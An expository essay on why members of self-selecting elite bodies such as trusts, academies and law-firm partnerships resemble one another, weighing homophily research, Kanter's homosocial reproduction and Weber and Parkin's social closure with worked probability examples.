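# Homosocial reproduction and cultural fit in elite bodies that choose their own members

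## Groups that choose their own members, and three claims about them

When one of a charity's six trustees retires, the replacement may be chosen by a vote in which only the other five take part. This is called co-optation, and a group whose current members decide who joins it is a self-selecting body. The current members are the incumbents, and the people they could realistically choose are the candidate pool. Many charitable trusts work this way, as do scientific academies, some company boards, a few senior courts and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the AI company Anthropic.

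Incumbents control entry to different degrees. The trustees of a charity like the one above control nearly every step, from who hears about the seat to the final vote. Members of a scientific academy nominate and elect newcomers, but they choose among researchers whose work editors and prize committees have already judged. Partners at an elite law firm or consultancy choose recruits from many applicants, but a sought-after applicant can turn down their offer and go elsewhere.

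Critics often say bodies that choose their own members reproduce themselves, which can mean three things. The resemblance claim is that new members are like the old ones. The preference claim is that they are alike because incumbents favour likeness. The harm claim is that the sameness makes the body worse at its work. Researchers can test the resemblance claim by comparing newcomers with incumbents. To test the preference claim, they need to know something about the people who could have been chosen but were not. To test the harm claim, they need a measure of how well the body does its work, and no such measure exists for many boards and academies.

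One of these claims can be true while another is false. Incumbents might favour their own kind without making the board worse. Kossinets and Watts (2009), in *Origins of Homophily in an Evolving Social Network*, list reasons to expect that similar people find it easier to judge one another, communicate and build trust, which can all help a board. Sameness can also do damage when nobody intended it. If every trustee of a hospital charity is a retired surgeon because only surgeons applied, the board knows as little about nursing as it would if the surgeons had kept the nurses out. Advertising seats more widely would help that board, but it does little where incumbents would pass over the new applicants anyway.

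### Homophily

The resemblance claim reflects a general pattern called homophily, in which ties form more often between similar people than between dissimilar ones. The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton popularized the term in a 1954 essay on friendship in two communities, Hilltown and Craftown. They used it to mean that people tend to make friends with those who resemble them in some particular way. *Modeling Homophily* (Lombardo, Nerli Ballati and Di Padova, 2016) takes up this definition before testing the theory by computer simulation. Lazarsfeld and Merton also distinguished status homophily, which is likeness in traits such as race, sex, age, religion, education and occupation, from value homophily, which is likeness in attitudes and beliefs.

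Researchers have found this pattern almost everywhere they have looked. In *Birds of a Feather*, a review of the field, McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001) found it in marriage, friendship, advice at work and acquaintance. In one national sample of American adults with at least two confidants, only 8% named someone of another race, less than a seventh of the racial mixing expected if people chose confidants at random.

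None of this establishes why ties tend to connect similar people. McPherson and colleagues divide homophily into two parts. Baseline homophily is the amount that would arise if people formed ties at random, given how many people of each kind there are to meet. Inbreeding homophily is whatever exceeds that baseline. In a footnote, they warn against treating the two as opportunity and preference, because the excess includes personal preference, the sorting of people into clubs and workplaces, and similarity on one trait that comes with similarity on another.

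Kossinets and Watts distinguish induced from choice homophily differently. They define induced homophily as what random mixing *within* people's actual groups would produce, and choice homophily as the remainder. If a male investment banker's friends are nearly all men, his circle looks heavily skewed compared with the whole population, but it may not look skewed compared with the other bankers on his floor, who are also mostly men. Similarly, a board's newcomers will nearly always look like a narrow choice when compared with the national population. Testing the preference claim requires comparing them with the candidate pool. The pool effect is resemblance that arises because the pool already resembles the incumbents, without any preference for likeness.

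### Liking people who agree with you

There is good reason to suspect some preference all the same. The classic evidence comes from the psychologist Donn Byrne. Byrne and Clore (1966), in *Predicting interpersonal attraction toward strangers presented in three different stimulus modes*, gave 120 students at the University of Texas a survey of twelve opinions on matters such as racial integration, political parties and classical music. Each student then learned how a stranger had answered the same twelve questions, from a film, a tape or a paper form, and rated how much they would like the stranger and how much they would like to work with them. The two ratings together ran from 2 to 14. Attraction rose in a straight line with the share of opinions in common:

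attraction = 6.74 × (share of opinions in common) + 5.06

By this formula, a stranger who agreed on three questions out of twelve would score about 6.7, and one who agreed on nine would score about 10.1. Whether the answers were presented on film, tape or paper made no significant difference. The item about working together makes the experiment fairly similar to a board filling a vacancy, but it is otherwise quite different, since undergraduates were rating strangers with nothing at stake.

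A later meta-analysis, *Is actual similarity necessary for attraction?* (Montoya, Horton and Kirchner, 2008), pooled 460 effect sizes from 313 laboratory and field investigations. Attraction correlated at 0.47 with actual similarity and at 0.39 with perceived similarity. But the effect of actual similarity shrank once people had interacted and was no longer significant in existing relationships, while perceived similarity predicted attraction at every stage. If that carries over to boards, a candidate's actual similarity to incumbents will matter when they have barely met, but after years of acquaintance incumbents will respond to the similarity they perceive.

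The four experiments in *Self essentialist reasoning underlies similarity attraction effect*, with 2,290 participants, suggest that a shared trait matters so much because people infer broader agreement from it in two steps. People who think their own traits spring from an inner essence class someone who shares one of those traits as "like me", and then assume that the two of them agree about the world in general. The effect appeared even with trivial similarities, and it weakened when the experimenters interrupted either step. On this account, a trustee who learns that a candidate went to the same school might assume that they agree about investment policy, even though they have never discussed it.

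Telling people to value difference may not help much. Dolan (2024), in *Similarity-attraction proves to be a surprisingly unshakable psychological effect*, reports four studies of 2,664 Americans. The more similar participants thought an ethnic, religious or political outgroup was to themselves, the closer the contact they wanted with it. In three of the studies, some participants first read a passage celebrating the differences between groups, but the link was just as strong among them.

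Liking someone does not always mean choosing them. McCarthy, Van Iddekinge and Campion (2010), in *Are Highly Structured Job Interviews Resistant to Demographic Similarity Effects?*, studied nearly 20,000 applicants for a managerial-level job in one large organisation. They found no association between interviewers' ratings and whether the applicant was of the same sex or race as the interviewer. The earlier studies they tabulate found effects ranging from none to moderate. A study of 153 police officers seeking promotion to sergeant found a medium-sized effect of shared race, while a study of 12,203 students interviewed by a manufacturing firm's recruiters found no effect of race or sex.

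McCarthy and colleagues attribute their null result to the structure of the interviews. By the criteria they use, interviewers in a properly structured interview ask every candidate the same questions, score the answers on anchored scales and may not discuss candidates between interviews. Five trustees discussing a list of names follow almost none of these rules unless they deliberately adopt them. The null result also covers only sex and race, whereas Byrne and Clore varied opinions. The evidence therefore makes a preference for similar candidates plausible in a self-selecting body, but it also suggests that procedure can keep at least some forms of that preference out of the decision.

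### What a uniform board proves

Suppose that 80% of a candidate pool shares one background, say a private education, and that the incumbents do not care about it in the least. The figure is not extreme: in one national survey that McPherson and colleagues cite, the median American workplace was 80% white. Treat five appointments as five random draws from a large pool. The chance that all five people share the common background is 0.8 multiplied by itself five times, or about 33%. The chance of exactly four is 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2, about 41%. Add the rare cases where the less common background dominates, and at least four of the five are of a kind about 74% of the time. Roughly three boards in four would look lopsided with nobody preferring anyone. (In a pool of only twenty people, sixteen of them privately educated, the chance of a uniform five drops to 28%, because each appointment uses up one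 of the sixteen.)

Now give the incumbents a preference. Sajjadi, Martin-Gutierrez and Karimi (2024), in *Unveiling homophily beyond the pool of opportunities*, express preference as a number, *h*: a chooser puts weight *h* on someone from their own group and 1 − *h* on someone from the other, so that 0.5 means indifference. Let the incumbents all come from the common background, with *h* at two thirds, which makes a like candidate count twice as much as an unlike one. The chance that any one appointee shares their background then rises from 80% to

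(0.8 × 2/3) ÷ (0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3) = 8/9, or about 89%.

Here is how often five such appointments would all be of one kind, for three different pools:

| Share of the pool with the common background | Indifferent incumbents | Incumbents who weight likeness two to one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 14% |
| 80% | 33% | 55% |
| 95% | 77% | 88% |

A single uniform board drawn from the 80% pool is weak evidence, since it is only about 1.7 times as likely under the preference as under indifference. Among a hundred such boards, we would expect about 33 uniform ones if incumbents are indifferent and about 55 if they have the preference, a gap too wide to attribute to chance. But this comparison works only if the researcher knows the makeup of the pool. If the true share is 89% rather than 80%, indifferent incumbents will also produce about 55 uniform boards in a hundred. Counting more boards does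 not correct this error, so the researcher has to find out who could have been chosen.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Incumbents from the 20% minority, with the same two-to-one preference, would pick one of their own only a third of the time and so would look open-minded.

Standard measures have this problem. Sajjadi and colleagues show that a common index, which compares the number of ties within groups with the number across them, measures the underlying preference correctly only when the groups are equal in size and equally active in forming ties. Their alternative holds each group's total number of ties fixed, counts the ways those ties could pair up at random, and finds the value of *h* that makes the observed number of cross-group ties most likely. They also tested it against two other habits that can indirectly lead people to form ties with others like themselves: connecting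 with people who are already popular and befriending friends of friends. The first did not affect their estimates, and the second affected them only slightly. Boards that ask their members to suggest names are presumably prone to both habits.

A harder problem is that incumbents help to create the pool they choose from. Kossinets and Watts followed the e-mail of 30,396 students, teachers and staff at a large American university over one academic year. Similar people were more likely than average to begin writing to each other. But the vast majority of new ties formed between people who already shared a contact or a group, and among them similarity had much less effect, in some cases none. Similar people were also more likely to end up in the same groups in the first place. Kossinets and Watts speculate that a weak preference for similar people, compounded over many rounds of this process,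 could produce a striking pattern. They did not test this by simulation, and their data did not include race or social class, where preferences may well be stronger.

A board can therefore vote even-handedly on a biased shortlist. If the trustees asked their friends for names, and chose those friends partly because they were alike, the vote will show a pool effect but no preference. Whether the preference claim is true of these trustees then depends on whether one starts measuring at the vote or at the shortlist. The shortlist seems the better starting point wherever incumbents draw it up themselves.

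Members can also become more alike after the vote. They may persuade one another, or those who do not fit may leave sooner; McPherson and colleagues note that ties between dissimilar people dissolve at a higher rate. Persuasion can change what a trustee thinks, though not where they went to school. A survey of opinions taken five years after an appointment is therefore poor evidence of why the incumbents chose that trustee.

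### Alike in what

Arguments about self-selecting bodies most often concern likeness in sex, class, schooling, career and opinion. A body can become more varied in one of these respects without becoming more varied in the others. For example, a board of six male barristers from two universities might, over a decade, co-opt three female barristers from the same two universities. The board would then be more varied in sex but unchanged in schooling and career. If the incumbents picked the three women for their agreement on the questions that used to divide the board, it would also be more uniform in opinion.

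Research on ordinary social ties shows that both the degree of likeness and its causes can differ by trait. According to McPherson and colleagues, ties between co-workers are more mixed in race and religion than ties people form elsewhere, but more alike in sex and education. In voluntary associations, the make-up of the group accounted for much of the likeness in sex, age and occupational prestige, while members' own choices of close associates mattered more for likeness in education. The members of a board could easily be alike in one trait because of the pool they were chosen from, and in another because the board prefers people like its current members.

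Traits are also correlated. Most former chief executives are men, so incumbents who insist on choosing one will mostly choose men, whatever they think about women. This is one reason to ask which kind of similarity a theory is about. The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter wrote about managers who trust people of their own social kind, and Lauren Rivera wrote about recruiters who look for shared pastimes and manners.

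Opinion is the hardest of these to observe, even for members. McPherson and colleagues report that people tend to assume their friends agree with them because points of disagreement never come up. Incumbents may therefore wrongly believe they have chosen someone like-minded. An outsider with only a list of names, sexes and universities can make the opposite mistake and count a board as varied when its members have agreed on every important vote for years.

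## Homosocial reproduction: Kanter's argument from uncertainty

Kanter's theory of homosocial reproduction, in which managers choose successors of their own social kind, grew out of her study of one large American company. Her book *Men and Women of the Corporation* (1977) gives the company the pseudonym Industrial Supply Corporation, or Indsco. According to Brewis and Pecis (2019), in *Rosabeth Moss Kanter*, she chose it for its size, its influence and its claim to be socially conscious. It had also recently begun to bring women into management, as Zimmer (1988) notes in *Tokenism and Women in the Workplace*, although most of its women still did typically female jobs. A company that professed good intentions but had few women managers is a useful place to look for causes other than open hostility.

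Kanter built her theory from observing people at work and interviewing them. Indsco's managers were nearly all white men, and they were also alike in dress, grooming and manner, though no rule required it. When they considered someone for promotion, they cared about his loyalty and whether he would fit in. Campbell's review of *Men and Women of the Corporation* quotes Kanter's remark that the title of William Whyte's 1956 bestseller about managers, *The Organization Man*, "meant exactly what it said".

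Kanter borrowed this image from the sociologist Wilbert Moore, who wrote *The Conduct of the Corporation* (1962). According to Kanter, Moore compared the corporation to a kinship system based on "homosexual reproduction", with men producing other men in their own image. She used both that phrase and the word "homosocial". Later writers kept "homosocial", which suits her argument better because the likeness she had in mind included background and manner as well as sex.

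Throughout the book, Kanter explains people's behavior by the positions they hold. She argues that women at Indsco who supervised their staff too closely did so because they had little power and were under scrutiny themselves. She likewise treats the managers' preference for people like themselves as a response to the job.

### From uncertainty to likeness

Kanter starts from the premise that a company can specify little of a manager's work in advance. It can tell a machine operator what to do and count the output, but it cannot write down what the head of a division should do when a big customer wavers or a rival cuts its prices. The results of that decision may take years to appear, and by then they will also reflect the economy and the work of several hundred other people. Superiors therefore cannot instruct the manager closely or judge him reliably afterwards. They have to give him discretion,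 and since he could do a lot of damage before anyone noticed, they want somebody they can trust.

Trusting someone in this sense means being able to predict what he will do when nobody is checking. The best basis for that prediction would be long experience of him in a similar post, but superiors usually lack this and rely on social likeness instead. If a candidate's upbringing and career resemble their own, they can assume he would do what they would do. Likeness also makes communication easier. Managers spend much of the day talking, often in a hurry and with incomplete information, and people from the same background can leave more unsaid. Both advantages matter more when the work is harder to specify and judge, so people in more uncertain posts will be more alike.

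Kanter's argument does not require hostility to outsiders. A manager may think highly of women in general and still feel unable to judge the particular woman in front of him. Theories of social closure, by contrast, trace exclusion to a group's wish to guard its advantages. Kanter's argument also leaves open whether homosocial reproduction does harm, although having attended the same school as a candidate may make a chooser more confident in his forecasts without making them more accurate.

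Kanter made the argument in words, but a small calculation shows what it predicts. Suppose that candidates' true suitability for a post varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that candidates who resemble the incumbents and candidates who do not are equally suitable on average. The incumbents wrongly expect the unlike candidates to be 5 points worse. They also see each candidate's record, which reflects suitability plus luck. A sensible judge gives a record less weight the more luck there is in it, and falls back on prior expectations for the rest:

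estimate = *w* × record + (1 − *w*) × expected average, where *w* = 1 ÷ (1 + *v*)

Here *v* is the variance of luck divided by the variance of suitability. It is small in a job with a clear score and large in a job like the divisional head's. To draw level, an unlike candidate needs a record that is better by *v* × 5 points. If one candidate of each kind applies, and suitability and luck both follow a bell curve, the results are as follows:

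| Luck relative to suitability (*v*) | Lead in the record that the unlike candidate needs | Chance that the unlike candidate wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 points | 49% |
| 1 | 5 points | 40% |
| 4 | 20 points | 26% |

In the last row the incumbents favour likeness by nearly three to one, although their mild doubt about outsiders is the same as in the first. The only change is that the record is less informative. The results are the same whether the incumbents doubt an outsider's trustworthiness, as in Kanter's account, or competence. A finding that likeness rises with uncertainty would therefore fit either explanation.

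### Uncertainty and promotion in law firms

Kanter did not test the prediction. Zimmer criticises her for drawing conclusions about the effects of women's small numbers from a single case, without comparing organisations or differently composed groups within Indsco. The same criticism applies to her argument about uncertainty, because testing it requires comparing more and less uncertain posts.

The sociologist Elizabeth Gorman made that comparison in *Work Uncertainty and the Promotion of Professional Women* (2006). She studied promotion to partner in American law firms, where the existing partners decide which of the firm's salaried lawyers, called associates, will join them. Using a sample of firms from 1995, she scored each firm's mix of practice on three things that make legal work uncertain: how many types of practice one lawyer handles, how much the work calls for professional judgement,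 and how much lawyers must deal with other parties. For each of the three, promotions were less likely to go to women in firms with higher scores. Gorman also summarised the results in a 2006 talk, covered in the University of Virginia School of Law's *Gender Influences Law Firm Hiring, Promotion, Sociology Professor Says*.

Gorman's explanation has more to do with doubts about women's competence than with trust, which is central to Kanter's. She reasons that when partners can learn little about ability from a candidate's record, they rely on stereotypes of men as more competent. Women hold such stereotypes too, so on this explanation the partners' sex should matter little. Yet Gorman found that uncertain work hurt women's chances most in firms where a high proportion of partners were men. Kanter's argument predicts this, because the higher that proportion is, the fewer partners resemble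 a female candidate. Both processes could easily operate in the same firm.

Gorman's result may have other explanations. She acknowledges that female associates leave law firms at a higher rate than male ones, so fewer remain when partnership decisions are made. For departures to explain her result, women would have to leave more often where the work is more uncertain, which is quite possible if they can see that their prospects there are worse. Han, in *Who is the Real Gatekeeper*, proposes that uncertainty affects candidates as well as the people choosing them, because women who have faced discrimination may see applying for a senior post as riskier and hold back. Han extends the argument from lawyers to general managers but offers propositions without new data.

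Clients may also influence the choice. Beckman and Phillips, in *Interorganizational Determinants of Promotion*, found that elite law firms promoted more women when their corporate clients had women as chief executive, general counsel or board director, and that the effect was stronger in firms with few clients. They attribute this mainly to the bargaining power of clients the firm depends on, though they think likeness also plays a part. If so, some partners who seem to prefer people like themselves are choosing people who resemble their clients.

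In November 2005, according to the figures Gorman cites, women were about 48% of law students and 44% of associates but only 17% of partners. Uncertainty may explain some of this drop, since firms can judge a student partly on grades, whereas no grade measures a future partner. But a good part of it is a pool effect, because many of the partners of 2005 had entered the profession when far fewer women did. The gap has not closed with time, however. The 2026 conference paper *Unpacking the Drivers of Gender Disparities in Promotion to Law Firm Partnership* reports that women join elite professional firms in roughly equal numbers with men but still typically make up less than a quarter of their leaders.

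*Organizational Determinants of Law Firm Integration*, by Chambliss, cites a 1990 study in which James Baron and Andrew Newman found that employers undervalued work done mostly by women and non-white people, and did so most in certain kinds of job, including those with ambiguous performance criteria. This evidence about pay fits the idea that vague standards leave room for social judgements, though setting a wage differs from choosing a colleague.

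More recent studies use personnel records to isolate the effect of likeness. The economists Zoë Cullen and Ricardo Perez-Truglia followed employees of a large commercial bank in Southeast Asia as their managers changed. Men advanced faster when they had more face-to-face contact with male managers, according to the American Economic Association's summary, *Bonding with the boss* (2023). UCLA Anderson Review reports that ten quarters after the change, men who had moved to a male manager were earning at least 13% more than men who had moved to a female one. The gap in promotions opened only after the first year, which Cullen and Perez-Truglia take as a sign that it came from relationships built over breaks and conversation. This differs a little from Kanter's account, in which likeness substitutes for knowing someone, because at the bank likeness seems to have helped men get to know their managers.

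Bircan, Friebel and Stahl, in *Gender Promotion Gaps in Knowledge Work*, studied an earlier career stage. They analysed over 10,000 investment projects at a financial institution and found that much of the gap in promotions between men and women came from who had been chosen to lead project teams. Male supervisors favoured male bankers. Gorman had described a similar process in law firms, where partners give the better assignments to men, who learn more from them and may be better qualified by the time of the partnership vote. A study of the vote alone would then find no preference for men. Neither the bank study nor Bircan, Friebel and Stahl's compares more uncertain posts with less uncertain ones, so they strengthen the case that people favour others like themselves but don't show that uncertainty is the reason.

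### A job with a clear score

If Kanter is right, the preference should fade where performance is easy to measure. Gorman's example is a marathon runner. Someone who finishes in three hours will probably take about as long next time, whereas "there's no cookbook formula for winning at litigation". A coach who picks runners by their times has no reason to consider whether they went to a familiar school. If the team is still more uniform than the pool of runners, uncertainty about performance cannot explain it, and better explanations would be the coach's tastes or a wish to keep others out.

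Some evidence for Kanter's argument also comes from jobs with little uncertainty. Brewis and Pecis cite Kathy Ferguson's 1984 finding that organisations tend to give people who differ from the majority only jobs that rules govern closely. Superiors need little trust in the people who do these jobs, because they can check whether someone followed the rules.

Clear measures of a candidate's performance often come from a different job than the one being filled. A salesman's figures may be exact but provide little evidence of how he would run a sales office, so promoting him is an uncertain decision even if his record is excellent. Self-selecting bodies often face this problem. There is no exact measure of performance for a charity trustee, a senior judge or a person who oversees an AI company, and a distinguished career in another field is only weak evidence of how someone will do the new work.

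Scientific academies elect members largely to honour past work, and a new member may have few duties that require much trust. Kanter's argument therefore predicts that academicians will have only a weak preference for people like themselves, at least when electing ordinary members. If their preference were as strong as that of corporate managers, most of it would need another explanation.

### When outsiders do the choosing

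Kanter's argument is that people favour candidates who are like themselves, so women who choose members should favour women for the same reasons that men favour men. But a woman who has just joined a body made up mostly of men may not be free to act on that preference, and Kanter had a separate theory about women in that position.

Kanter's theory of tokenism concerns groups in which one kind of person outnumbers another by around 85 to 15. She held that the few, whom she called tokens, attract constant scrutiny, and that the majority exaggerates its difference from them and pushes them into stereotyped roles. She attributed this to their rarity rather than to being female, so she recommended hiring women in batches. Zimmer objects that men who are rare often do well. In one study, men were 15% of elementary school teachers but 79% of principals. She also cites research in which men's hostility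 grew as women became more numerous, and concludes that the problem is sexism, which higher numbers alone will not cure. Janice Yoder's 1991 review of the data found the effects only among token women in occupations considered inappropriate for women, according to psychsafety.com's summary of *Men and Women of the Corporation*.

Tokens at Indsco also faced tests of loyalty to the majority, according to Brewis and Pecis. A woman in that position might therefore avoid sponsoring other women. Kanter also found that women at Indsco generally preferred male bosses. She explained this by the men's better access to power, which made them more likely to succeed. An outsider might choose an insider as a colleague for much the same reason.

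Gorman's earlier study (2005) provides some evidence on whom women choose when they hire. She coded the hiring criteria of 887 law firms as stereotypically masculine, feminine or neutral, and identified new recruits by comparing the firms' entries in legal directories for 1994 and 1995, using first names to tell men from women. (HRM Guide's *Gender Sterotypes* (2005) gives the number of firms as 700.) Firms that listed more masculine criteria, such as a willingness to take the initiative, hired a higher proportion of men. Firms also hired a higher proportion of women when the partner in charge of hiring was a woman.

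This does not prove that the hiring partner made the difference. Firms that already welcomed women may have been more likely both to put a woman in charge of hiring and to hire women, and female applicants may have preferred such firms. Other evidence also suggests that the makeup of senior staff matters, though. Chambliss and Uggen (2000), in *Men and Women of Elite Law Firms*, studied 97 firms from 1980 to 1990 and found that firms with more partners from an underrepresented group tended to have more associates from it. The association was statistically significant for women and Asian Americans, but not for African Americans or Hispanics. Bircan and colleagues found that women bankers benefited from having female supervisors, and Inderscience (2026) reports a similar effect when women sit on the committee that prepares executive appointments.

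The Southeast Asian bank is an exception. Men there progressed faster under male managers, but women progressed at the same rate whether their manager was a man or a woman. A theory based on likeness alone does not explain this difference, which would make more sense if female managers had less influence over promotions, or if women socialised less with their managers.

Female hiring partners in Gorman's law firms favoured women more than male hiring partners did, and this gap was widest where women partners were scarcest. So being rare did not stop women from hiring women, although the loyalty tests at Indsco might suggest it would. As women's share of partners rose, the gap narrowed, but Gorman could not tell whether this was because women favoured women less or because men favoured them more. Women made up more than 28% of the partners in virtually none of her firms, so her data do not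 cover firms where women could outvote men.

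## Social closure: Weber, Parkin and the guarding of advantage

Kanter's managers hesitate over outsiders because they cannot tell what an outsider would do in the job. People can also turn outsiders away because they know the outsiders would take a share of something the members want to keep. Sociologists call this social closure, which means that a group restricts access to its advantages by whatever criterion marks outsiders. The idea comes from Max Weber's *Economy and Society*, published in 1922, after his death.

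In *Open and Closed Relationships*, a section published in English in 1947, Weber calls a relationship open if its rules turn away nobody who wants to take part and is able to. It is closed to the extent that the rules exclude certain people, limit their participation or attach conditions to it. The conditions he lists include tests, probation, birth, the purchase of a share and election by ballot. He adds that a group whose members can sell or bequeath their places to anyone is to that extent open to outsiders, unless the other members have to ratify the newcomer. Co-optation always requires ratification by the existing members.

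On this account, members open or close the group to newcomers depending on which would leave them better off. The guilds and democratic city-states of Antiquity and the Middle Ages sought new members when they needed numbers to be secure, and restricted membership when they had a valuable monopoly to protect.

### Why the trait is secondary

Suppose eight boatmen carry passengers across a river and earn £1,200 a week between them, or £150 each. Four more boatmen arrive, the number of passengers stays the same, and everyone's share falls to £100. If the original eight can get the newcomers banned, they go back to £150. They need some ground for the ban, but the newcomers' religion, accent or home village would protect their earnings equally well, as long as the rule excludes all four newcomers and none of the eight. If the newcomers had attracted enough extra passengers to push the total above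 £1,800, the eight would have earned more by welcoming them.

Weber argues that when competition for an advantage grows, some competitors use a visible trait of the others, such as race, language, religion or descent, as a pretext for shutting them out. They choose whichever trait is most readily available, even a superficial difference of custom, and people then cultivate and intensify these small differences. Closure therefore produces some of the likeness inside a closed group. Weber thinks "pure" physical types are often products of closure, and that rules counting only children of two insiders as full members probably always are.

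His main evidence is the American South. He says white Southerners began to abhor sexual relations with black people only at Emancipation, when freed people demanded equal civil rights. Black Southerners had become competitors, though their appearance had not changed. He also says that racial antipathy was quite foreign to the planters and strongest among poor whites, whose standing depended on having black people below them.

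But Virginia had passed a law against marriage between white and black people in 1691, long before Emancipation. Weber also takes the large population of mixed descent as evidence against a natural antipathy, though many people of that descent were born because slaveholders coerced enslaved women. According to Banton, in *Collective Action*, the chapter consists of notes from about 1911 that Weber's widow found, titled and published as if he had meant them to be a chapter.

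Weber gives a case where the trait did matter and no monopoly was at stake. According to an ancient report, Scythian ladies oiled their hair with butter, which went rancid, while Greek ladies used perfumed oil. Every attempt to bring the two together socially failed because the Greeks disliked the smell of the butter.

### Exclusion and usurpation

Few sociologists used the idea of social closure until the 1970s, when the British sociologist Frank Parkin made it the centre of *Marxism and Class Theory* (1979). Parkin wanted to define classes by what they do to one another, rather than by their place in the economy, as Marxists do. He distinguished exclusion, in which a privileged group protects its position against people below it, from usurpation, in which the people below try to take some of its advantages.

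Exclusion and usurpation need different methods. Mackert (2021), in *Social Life as Collective Struggle*, explains that in Parkin's account the law usually backs exclusion, for instance by enforcing property rights, while usurpation depends on strikes, marches and pickets, which are often close to illegal. Similarly, the incumbents of a self-selecting body can exclude someone by never mentioning their name, while those excluded have to complain in public.

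A group can take from those above it and shut out those below it at the same time. A trade union that strikes for higher pay takes from the employer, and if it also wins a closed shop, in which only its members may do the work, it shuts out other workers. Parkin gave the example of the white working class of South Africa, which sided with employers against the black majority. People who have been excluded may therefore exclude others once they have advantages to protect.

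The London Review of Books' review of *Marxism and Class Theory* objects that "usurpationary closure", Parkin's name for the second strategy, is a contradiction in terms, since usurpers attack a restriction. It also argues that a class excludes others because it is already dominant, and that Parkin has this backwards. The second point is plainly right about boards and academies, where incumbents can exclude people because the rules give them the vote. Closure theory is useful mainly as an account of how they will use that vote.

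Parkin and Weber tend to assume that people with a common interest will act on it together. Mackert criticises this assumption and points out that powerful groups have internal conflicts too. One of the eight boatmen might quietly hire a newcomer at a low wage. Banton describes the same problem in unions, where a worker can get the higher pay without joining, which is one reason unions want a closed shop. Five trustees with a formal vote can coordinate far more easily than a profession of thousands, but any one of them may still want to bring in an ally against the other four.

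### How a credential can close a group that looks open

Parkin also described a shift from collective to individual criteria for exclusion. Collective criteria, such as race, religion or noble birth, admit or exclude people because of the group they come from, while individual criteria, such as property and educational credentials, apply to each person separately. Parkin thought modern capitalist societies had moved a long way towards individual criteria, which are easier to defend because in principle anyone can meet them.

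Suppose a profession that once admitted only members' children opens its entrance examination to everybody, but requires three years of unpaid training first. Of the 1,000 young people in the area, 100 are members' children. Sixty of those 100 can afford the training, as can 36 of the other 900. The examiners are fair and half of each group passes, so the profession admits 30 members' children and 18 others. Members' children are a tenth of the young people but more than 60% of those admitted.

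The likeness is a pool effect that the incumbents produced by setting the training requirement, just as trustees produce one by drawing a shortlist from their friends. If the incumbents now extend the training to five years, and this cuts the candidates to 50 members' children and 18 others, the profession will admit only 34 people, nearly three-quarters of them members' children. The newcomers will be fewer and more alike than before, even though every candidate will still have had a fair examination.

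In the first version, 70 of the 100 members' children did not get in, though all of them would have under a rule of birth. Parkin saw this as a real difference. Under a credential system, families who want to pass on their position have to work at it, through what he called "definite social exertions", a phrase Stephen Ball takes up in a study of how middle-class parents use school choice. A credential therefore closes a group less tightly than birth does, and it lets in some outsiders who will later defend the system that admitted them.

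The American sociologist Randall Collins went further in *The Credential Society* (1979), arguing that employers' demands for schooling had risen well beyond what most jobs required and that people learned most of their working skills on the job. If he is right, a longer training requirement is often better evidence of a wish to restrict entry than of more difficult work.

Credentials also differ from older advantages because closure creates much of their value. Mackert cites Heinz Steinert's observation that land exists whether or not anyone monopolises it, while a professional licence is worth something only because an association backed by the state has made it necessary. Fellowship of an academy similarly confers honour partly because few people have it, so the fellows have a reason to keep their number small. That reason doesn't require the fellows to be alike, since a brilliant outsider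 would probably add more to the academy's prestige than a mediocre friend.

Cardona Jaramillo (2015), in *Social Closure in Markets, Families, and Networks*, distinguishes market closure from group closure. Lawyers practise market closure when they stop non-lawyers from arguing cases, and group closure when they limit who may become a lawyer. In a computer simulation of competing professional groups, the more tightly a group restricted its own membership, the less it gained from closing the market, and inequality between groups was not greatest when both kinds of closure were at their highest. But the simulation measures a whole group's share of the market, and members deciding whether to admit someone may care more about their own incomes.

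Among later theorists, Charles Tilly changes the idea of closure most, because his account does not require a plan. In *Durable Inequality* (1998) he described "opportunity hoarding", in which members of a network keep a valuable resource to themselves by using it in the ordinary way. Immigrants from the Italian town of Roccasecca came to dominate landscape gardening in Mamaroneck, New York, largely by passing work to relatives and friends, without having to agree to keep others out. Board seats can circulate among acquaintances in the same way.

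### Trust or advantage

Board members may be alike because incumbents trust people like themselves or because they are guarding an advantage. The board's composition alone cannot show which motive the incumbents had.

A body with a fixed number of seats is a problem for closure theory. When one of six trustees retires, the other five have to appoint somebody, and the newcomer receives a full share of the seat's benefits. Rejecting a candidate unlike themselves leaves the five with no larger share. The theory therefore predicts that they will choose someone similar only if a similar colleague would help protect their advantage, for example by voting against a larger board or lower fees, or if they want the seat to go to someone from their own wider circle. In the first case, the similarity that counts is a common interest, and schooling or manners matter only as signs of it.

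The two theories predict different choices when a seat brings little advantage but requires trust. The trustees of a village hall, for example, are unpaid and get little thanks, but one of them could empty the bank account. If incumbents are guarding an advantage, they should welcome almost anyone who volunteers, because a newcomer shares the work and takes nothing from them. If they rely on likeness for trust, they will still prefer people of their own kind. Strong favouritism towards similar people on such boards, after allowing for the candidate pool, would count against closure as the general explanation.

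Suppose the heart surgeons at a hospital vote on which newcomers may treat private patients. One applicant is a heart surgeon who went to the same medical school as they did, and the other is a kidney surgeon who trained abroad, has different habits and would refer heart patients to them. Trust based on likeness would lead them to choose the heart surgeon, but closure would lead them to choose the kidney surgeon, because the applicant most like them is also their closest rival. Guarding an advantage can therefore make a group more varied, provided the outsider helps its members without competing with them.

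Gorman found that law firms with more uncertain work promoted fewer women. This fits Kanter's argument, but it could also reflect closure. When standards are vague, partners who want to exclude someone can always say that the candidate lacks judgement. A clear score removes both the need to guess and the room for pretexts, so the finding does not separate the two explanations. A better test would compare posts whose work is equally hard to judge but whose rewards differ. Closure predicts more exclusion where partnership pays better, while Kanter's argument predicts this only if higher pay comes with more discretion.

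Zimmer cites research in which men became more hostile as women became more numerous. This fits closure better than unfamiliarity, because more women meant more competition for the men's positions. If unfamiliarity had been the main problem, greater contact should have reduced the hostility.

### Does closure explain too much?

Closure theory has expanded to cover nearly everything. Raymond Murphy's *Social Closure* treats closure as the principle behind domination by private property, Communist parties, credentials, race, language and gender. The encyclopedia entry *closure* notes that later exponents made closure the basis of all inequality, including caste. Cardona Jaramillo discusses Murphy under the heading "from explanation to mere description", and the criticism is fair. If every boundary counts as closure, calling a board closed means only that some people are not on it.

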